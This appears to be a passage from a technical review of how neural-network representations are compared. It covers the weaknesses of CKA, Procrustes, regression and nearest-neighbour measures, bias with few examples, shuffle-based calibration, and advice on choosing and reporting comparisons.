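No measure did well on the last two benchmarks, which used 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining and ten fine-tuning seeds. The same was true for 100 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. The correlations there were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little in these sets. It is also possible that the relevant differences appear only on the unusual inputs, so comparing representations on ordinary inputs could not find them.

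Accuracy is a crude standard, because two networks that are each right 80 per cent of the time have an accuracy difference of zero even if they make their mistakes on entirely different examples. The benchmark *ReSi* also correlates similarity with differences in accuracy, but it adds a second group of tests in which the ground truth comes from differences that the designers build into the models.

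### Optimising data towards a high score

Ding and colleagues worked with representations from trained networks, while Cloos and colleagues used artificial data to study what a dataset needs to contain to get a high similarity score. They started with random noise that had the same number of rows and columns as a set of recordings from monkeys' brains, and repeatedly adjusted it to make it score as more similar to the recordings. As the score rose, they tested whether a classifier could read information about the monkeys' task from the adjusted noise.

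The clearest failure involved recordings from monkeys' frontal eye field, a brain area that helps to control eye movements. The monkeys saw coloured moving dots, and a cue told them to judge either the colour or the motion. A classifier could tell from the recordings whether a monkey was attending to colour or motion. It did markedly worse on the artificial data, even when their CKA with the recordings was close to 1. Unregularised regression could also give the artificial data a high similarity score when the classifier did poorly on them.

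Two representations can have a high similarity score even when one lacks information that the other contains. For the earlier spectrum with eigenvalues 100, 25, 4 and 1, a copy without the two smallest components has a CKA of 0.999 with the original. If the cue is on the third component, the copy lacks it. The angular Procrustes score is 0.87, which reflects the loss more clearly.

However, the threshold for a good score varied across measures and sets of recordings. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen nine tenths of the way from chance to its level on the real recordings. For one set of recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for one set and 0.8 for another.

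The order in which the artificial data acquired the components depended strongly on the spectrum. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variances, each component appeared at nearly the same score as before. This suggests that one could estimate in advance, from the variances alone, which components a given score requires.

These experiments show that data with a high CKA can lack task information, but they don't show how often this happens in trained networks. The optimisation changes the data in whatever way raises the score fastest, whereas a network trained on a task also has to represent that task. The classifier's accuracy is also an imperfect measure of task information, because the classifier sometimes decoded the task better from the artificial data than from the recordings. Removing small components from the recordings did not explain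 this, so the cause remains unclear.

### Important features with little variance

The damage from ignoring small components depends on what they contain. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on a task whose relevant features were known. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to copy one entry of the list, and the other had to indicate whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. These two features, the copied entry and the parity of the sum, were statistically independent, and the networks learned both perfectly.

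Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature for about 5 per cent. The first two principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time. It did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four.

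As a result, a network trained on both features looked very similar under RSA to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard feature from different seeds did not look especially similar.

The order of learning partly explains this difference. The network learns the easy feature first, and that feature continues to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrows the gap. Features present in 10 per cent of the training data also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent, again with no difference in accuracy.

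There are also more ways to compute a complex feature than a simple one. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network could use a neuron for "at least one input is 1" and a neuron for "both are 1", and subtract the second from the first. Another could use a neuron for "only the first is 1" and a neuron for "only the second is 1", and add them.

| Inputs | Network A's neurons | Network B's neurons | Output of both |
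|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A represents the two middle inputs identically, while network B does so for the first and last. Each hidden layer has two principal components after centring. The smaller one, with a third of the variance, is the XOR pattern, which both networks share. The larger one is a by-product of how each network computes XOR, and it differs completely between them. CKA between the two layers is only 0.2, even though the networks compute the same function and share the only component that the output uses.

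Here the large component is specific to each network and the small one is shared, the reverse of what one would expect from the 2019 argument. The result also complicates Yamins and Nayebi's idea that harder tasks make networks more alike, because the two networks' hidden layers are not linearly equivalent even though neither has more neurons than it needs.

The bias towards simple features is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. Shape accounted for the most variance, although the networks learned it most slowly. In the small networks, combining the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. So a large component isn't necessarily a simple feature or an important one.

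### Irrelevant noise with a lot of variance

Large components can also be irrelevant to the task. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to train networks to solve the same task in different ways by penalising a new network for being similar to a reference network. They realised that, with the wrong similarity measure, the new network could avoid the penalty by copying the reference solution exactly and adding strong, irrelevant activity in other directions.

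A mathematical derivation, not an experiment, shows that adding noise to a reference network's representation can bring CKA between the original and the new network close to zero. The score for regression that predicts the new network from the reference also falls, because the reference can't predict the noise. The score in the opposite direction stays at 1, because the new network still contains everything in the reference.

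The outcome depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose the reference has three components with variance 1, and the new network has the same three plus a hundred components of noise. With many examples, the formulas give the following scores.

| Variance of each noise component | Linear CKA | NBS | Regression, new from reference | Regression, reference from new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1 |
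| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 1 |

The first row favours CKA because its squared weighting largely removes the effect of noise spread thinly over many directions, even though this noise makes up 77 per cent of the variance. NBS is more sensitive to small components, which helps if they contain information but hurts if they contain noise. CKA has no advantage once the noise components are as large as the real ones.

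Qian and Pehlevan also conclude that noise drives RSA to zero, but this is false for their version of RSA, which takes the cosine between two uncentred tables of squared distances. Strong noise in many directions makes all the distances in the new network nearly equal, so the score approaches the cosine between the reference's table and a constant table. That cosine is the mean of the reference's squared distances divided by their root mean square. For three normally distributed components with equal variance, it is about 0.77, however many examples there are. The score does fall towards zero if the tables are correlated instead.

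Qian and Pehlevan therefore based their penalty on the regression that predicts the reference from the new network. In one task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to add up the signal that the cue selects. Networks trained without the penalty, from ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, could predict each other's activity almost perfectly. Networks trained with the penalty solved the task with quite different, oscillating activity. The task therefore does not require the agreement found between ordinary networks. That agreement must come from the solutions that training tends to find, as in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed.

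### Model stitching

Another way to compare two representations is to test whether one can replace the other. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small added layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, A's representation contains the information B's later layers need, in a form the added layer can convert.

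In the XOR example, network B adds its two neurons to get the output. A linear connection that sends "first minus second" from network A to B's first neuron, and zero to B's second, makes the combined network correct on all four inputs. The two networks therefore match perfectly under stitching, although their CKA is 0.2. Irrelevant noise doesn't affect the result, because the connection can give it zero weight.

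Like regression, a linear stitch can amplify weak signals, so it reveals little about variance or distances. Restricting the connection to rotations and reflections makes the test stricter. A more flexible connection can learn part of the task itself, and stitching from an untrained network is a useful control for this.

Successful stitching also shows only that B can use A's representation, not that A uses it in the same way. Probes measure whether information is present, but stitching could show how much B's later layers, which were trained to use a particular kind of representation, depend on the small components. The test would be to remove A's components before stitching, starting with the smallest, and measure how far accuracy falls.

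### What variance indicates about use

The effect of a component on an output depends on its variance and on the weights that read it. If an output is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons with weights w, component k contributes

aₖ(vₖᵀw)²

to the variance of that output, where aₖ is the component's variance and vₖ its direction. A component with a hundredth of the variance of another has the same effect if the weight along its direction is ten times as large. CKA, NBS and RSA depend on aₖ but not on w, so none of them can measure use.

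Lampinen and colleagues found signs of such compensation in the network trained on an easy and a hard feature. They computed the average difference between the representations of inputs with and without a feature, and added multiples of it to the hidden layer. This flipped the network's answers for that feature on every input. Its answers for the other feature changed only when the addition was extremely large. A much smaller addition was enough to flip the answers for the hard feature, as one would expect if the output weights are larger along its direction.

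In practice, a component's variance may still correlate with how much the network uses it. Weight decay discourages the large output weights that a network would need to rely on weak signals. The same researchers cite work on ResNets trained on ImageNet in which simpler features tended to influence the network's decisions more, although complex ones also contributed.

Variance is a better guide to what new training will pick up. Lampinen and colleagues trained further classifiers on the trained networks' representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but increasingly favoured the easy one as both became more predictive. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' argument that scale affects learning.

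## Choosing and reporting a similarity measure

No measure did best in every test, so the choice depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) gives similar advice. It compared how well measures separate families of models, and those that allow fewer adjustments when aligning two representations did better. However, this comparison assumes that models should be more alike within a family than across families, just as the layer-matching test assumed that corresponding layers should be alike.

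### Four questions and what the scores can answer

| Question | Measure | What a high score shows | What a low score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the overall pattern of distances the same? | Linear CKA, or RSA on Euclidean distances | The largest components match in pattern and relative size | The largest components differ, possibly because of a few examples |
| Does most of the variance match, small components included? | Procrustes distance or NBS | A rotation turns one representation into the other with little left over | Components with much of the variance differ, though they may be noise |
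| Can a linear readout recover one representation from the other? | Regression or regularised CCA, on held-out examples | Most of the target's variance is present in the other network at some strength | Some large component isn't linearly available, or there are too few examples to fit the map |
| Do examples have the same nearest neighbours? | Nearest-neighbour overlap | The same examples are close together, at whatever distance | The closest examples differ, even if larger clusters match |

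A high CKA does not show that two networks contain the same information. In BERT, CKA stayed high after a layer had lost more than half of its useful information about sentiment. CKA is easier to justify when a researcher has no particular task in mind. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, cite a proof that an unnormalised relative of CKA equals the average difference, over random tasks, between the signals that linear readouts decode from two networks. But this average can be small even when the networks differ greatly on the task a researcher cares about.

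A high NBS guarantees a high regression score in both directions. A low NBS is harder to interpret, but regression can help explain it. If regression scores are high in both directions, the networks have the same components with different eigenvalues. If the score is high in only one direction, one network probably has extra components, which may be noise.

A regression score can be high even when a small component is missing entirely. A better way to check for a particular piece of information is to predict it directly or to report a separate score for each component.

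Nearest-neighbour overlap is the only measure in the table that ignores how far apart examples are. For each example, we find its k nearest neighbours in each network and compute the proportion the two lists share, then average over all examples. With n examples, unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, whatever their width, so ten neighbours among 1,000 examples give a chance level of about 0.01.

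Two networks can have a low neighbour overlap even when their distances are almost identical overall. With 1,000 examples and ten neighbours, the two networks in the earlier four-cluster example would have an overlap of about 0.04.

### A procedure, with a hypothetical pair of networks

Suppose a researcher trains two small language models that differ only in their random seed, and records one layer's activations on 100 texts of 100 tokens each. In both models, the first component accounts for 80 per cent of the variance and separates the first token of each text from the rest, a pattern that massive activations could cause. Ten medium components account for 1 per cent each, and a hundred small ones for 0.1 per cent each. The models share the first component and two of the medium ones. For simplicity, all other overlaps are zero.

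The two models share only 3 of their 111 components, yet the linear CKA between them is 0.999. A reader who saw only the CKA value would conclude that the representations are almost identical. The following steps would reveal that most components are not shared.

1. Inspect the spectrum of each network. CKA depends on squared variances, so the useful figure is the first component's share of their sum. Here it is 6,400 out of 6,411, or 99.8 per cent, which means that CKA will reflect little except whether the first components match.

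2. Look for examples or neurons that dominate the large components. The kurtosis of the first component's scores is 98, because it separates 1 per cent of the tokens from the rest. To check for dominant neurons, look at the squared entries of v₁. They add up to 1, so each is the share of the component's direction that one neuron accounts for.

3. Compute agreement for growing subspaces, with cut-offs only where the spectrum has a clear gap. Here the gaps come after components 1, 11 and 111, and the average squared cosine between the subspaces is 1, then 0.27, then 0.03. If a component is missing from the other network's top subspace but appears in a larger one, the networks share it but give it different amounts of variance.

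4. Repeat the comparison without the top components. If a few examples produce a component, leave out those examples and centre the data again, so that the result describes the ordinary examples. Otherwise, delete the component itself. Here CKA falls to 0.18.

5. Use pairs of seeds as the baseline. To test whether two training methods produce different representations, one could train ten networks with each. This gives 45 pairs within each method and 100 pairs between methods, and the question is whether the pairs between methods are less alike. Each network appears in many pairs, so error bars should come from resampling networks instead of pairs. If agreement between seeds is itself the question, pairs of untrained networks show how much of it comes from the architecture and the data.

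6. Compare the score with a permuted null, which is the distribution of scores after shuffling the examples of one network.

7. Report at least two measures with different weightings. The table shows three for the hypothetical models.

| | Linear CKA | NBS | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Without the first component | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The fourth step is still necessary with a second measure. An NBS of 0.82 also looks high, and 0.80 of it comes from the first component. A low mean squared CCA shows that most components differ, but it would be just as low if those components were noise.

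The copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had very different accuracies on misleading sentences, so a difference no larger than the between-seed baseline in the fifth step can still matter for behaviour.

### Bias when examples are few relative to neurons

With few examples, CKA is too high for related networks as well as unrelated ones. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two networks in which each neuron has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other network and is independent of all other neurons. Linear CKA is ρ² with unlimited examples, but with a fixed number it approaches 1 as the networks get wider, however small ρ is.

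For ρ = 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25. If r is the number of neurons divided by the number of examples, the measured CKA is approximately (ρ² + r)/(1 + r), and shuffling the examples reduces it to about r/(1 + r). The table gives the values for 1,000 examples.

| Neurons | Measured CKA | CKA after shuffling | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
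| 8,000 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The last column rescales the measured score so that the shuffled value becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. In this example, the rescaling recovers the true CKA at every width. The bias is this large only because the spectrum is flat, but scores for trained networks also have some bias. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models from the same family on 1,024 images, the shuffled scores rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

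Depth adds a second bias when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the 12-layer models and 3.5 for the 48-layer models. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage.

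Gröger and colleagues correct both biases with the same procedure:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairing of examples.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's table and recompute the score, at least 200 times.
3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If the reported result is the highest score over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must apply the same new order to every layer, and τ must be computed from the highest score in each shuffle. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still favours deep models. For CKA between two given layers, existing formulas that remove the bias gave nearly the same results as shuffling in simulations, but most other measures have no such formula.

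In the hypothetical language models, shuffling all the tokens reduces CKA to almost zero, so the calibrated score is still 0.999. This calibration does not protect against a dominant component, because the models do share it. However, Gröger and colleagues note that grouped examples require shuffles that preserve the groups. If the researcher shuffles whole texts and keeps every token in its position, first tokens remain paired with first tokens, and CKA stays at about 0.998. The calibrated score falls to about 0.18, the same as CKA without the first component.

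### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their captions. For each of the 204 model pairs, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They correlated these scores with the language models' ranking by capability.

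| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Calibration removed much of the trend with capability, but all 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance. With 1,024 examples, even a slight resemblance can be statistically significant, so a low p-value does not mean that two networks are very similar.

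Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are neighbours, but not on overall geometry or exact distances. When they used CKA with a bandwidth so narrow that only very close pairs of examples counted, many pairs of models were no more alike than expected by chance.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure is the proportion of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n examples with the smallest total length. After calibration, this score also rose with capability in the same 204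 pairs, and its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968.

This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because the two measures must agree to some extent. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each example and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

You and colleagues then adjusted for each model's overall scale and gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. In a moderately strict version, a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent counts for 0.39 of a full match. The average score fell to 39 per cent of its original value for nearest neighbours and 35 per cent for spanning trees, and under stricter versions the trend with capability weakened too. Without knowing how much the score falls for two seeds of the same model, it's unclear whether the drop reflects a difference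 between vision and language or happens in every comparison.

Neither paper compared networks trained from different seeds. When all the networks have the same architecture, width and depth inflate every pair's score equally, so they can't explain why some pairs agree more than others. This inflation does matter for claims that wider networks agree more across seeds.

### How many examples and neurons a comparison needs

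Xiong and colleagues studied estimation error using centred kernel distance (CKD), which is the distance between two networks' centred Gram matrices after each is divided by its network's number of neurons. CKD weights overlaps between components in the same way as linear CKA, but without the normalisation.

Much of the bias in such measures comes from terms that pair an example or a neuron with itself, because these terms are always large. Leaving them out gives an unbiased estimate of squared CKD. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance, so researchers can reduce the bias in these two measures but not eliminate it.

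They also prove that the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

CKD²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂.

M is the number of examples, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two networks. With 100 examples and 100 neurons from each network, ε is 0.03. Increasing just the number of examples to 10,000 reduces ε only to 0.020, whereas using 1,000 examples and 1,000 neurons from each network reduces it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of examples and neurons about equal.

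This rate does not depend on the complexity of the inputs. In simulations with random networks, error did not grow as the inputs went from 10 to 1,000 dimensions. Error followed a similar pattern in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, both for ImageNet photographs and for images from another collection, and in recordings from three visual areas in two monkeys. But the size of the constant is unknown, so researchers can't use the bound to calculate how many images are enough. To judge this, Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the error by resampling both examples and neurons, except when CKD is close to zero, where resampling is unreliable.

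The theory treats a layer's neurons as a random sample from a larger population, which is natural for brain recordings. Whether this suits a comparison of two trained networks depends on the question. A researcher comparing two particular layers has all their neurons, so only the examples are a sample. If the question is whether two training methods would produce the same geometry in very wide networks, the neurons are a sample too, and even networks trained by the same method from different seeds will differ by chance.

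CKD isn't normalised, which is a serious drawback for comparing networks. Doubling all of a representation's activations makes its Gram matrix four times as large, so the squared CKD between the original and the rescaled copy is nine times the squared norm of the original matrix. For two unrelated representations whose Gram matrices have that original norm, the squared CKD is only about twice the squared norm. By this measure, the rescaled copy is therefore further from the original than an unrelated network is. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't present CKD as better than CKA. They have no equally complete analysis of CKA's error, and recommend using several measures together.

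### The choice of examples

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) argue in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that what researchers compare matters more than which measure they use. They tested this on vowels, which can be placed in a plane defined by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Signal processing can estimate these resonances from a recording, so the vowels' positions provide a reference that does not depend on any of the models.

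In 15 languages, they used RSA to compare distances between vowels in this plane with distances in 27 representations of the same recordings. Pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, simple spectral features 0.85 and untrained networks 0.50. An untrained baseline is necessary because a score of 0.50 might otherwise look like evidence of learning.

Khaous and Wisniewski mainly asked how much the gap between pre-trained models and spectral features depends on choices that researchers rarely report. They drew 500 random subsets of the dataset's 28 English vowel categories at each of six sizes. Two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, although the gap they want to measure is only about 0.055. The number of vowels had almost no effect on the average gap, which changed by 0.005 between five vowels and all 28.

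Other choices also favoured some representations. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03. Reporting each model's best layer accounted for 46 per cent of the pre-trained models' margin over the spectral features, which have only one layer.

By contrast, RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of this agreement came from the large difference between trained and untrained models. Without the untrained and image-based controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

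The paper's title is too strong when applied to rankings. Rankings of the representations based on two random subsets of 14 English vowels had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.87 between rankings from RSA and Procrustes. With only five vowels in each subset, the correlation between subsets fell to 0.54. The choice of vowels therefore affected the ranking more than the choice of measure only when there were very few vowels.

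Five vowels give only ten pairwise distances, so these effects should be smaller in studies that compare thousands of single images. But averaging images into categories can matter just as much in those studies. With correlation distance, averaging the images of each class doubled the consistency between seeds in the last layer of All-CNN-C.

Khaous and Wisniewski tested summary statistics as a quick way to predict which choices would do damage, but none worked. They recommend listing every category in the comparison, stating the rule for including examples, repeating the analysis with different versions of that rule, and comparing models at the same relative depth. For comparisons between seeds, the equivalent is to state which images or tokens the analysis includes, whether each row is a single example or an average, and how researchers chose the layer.
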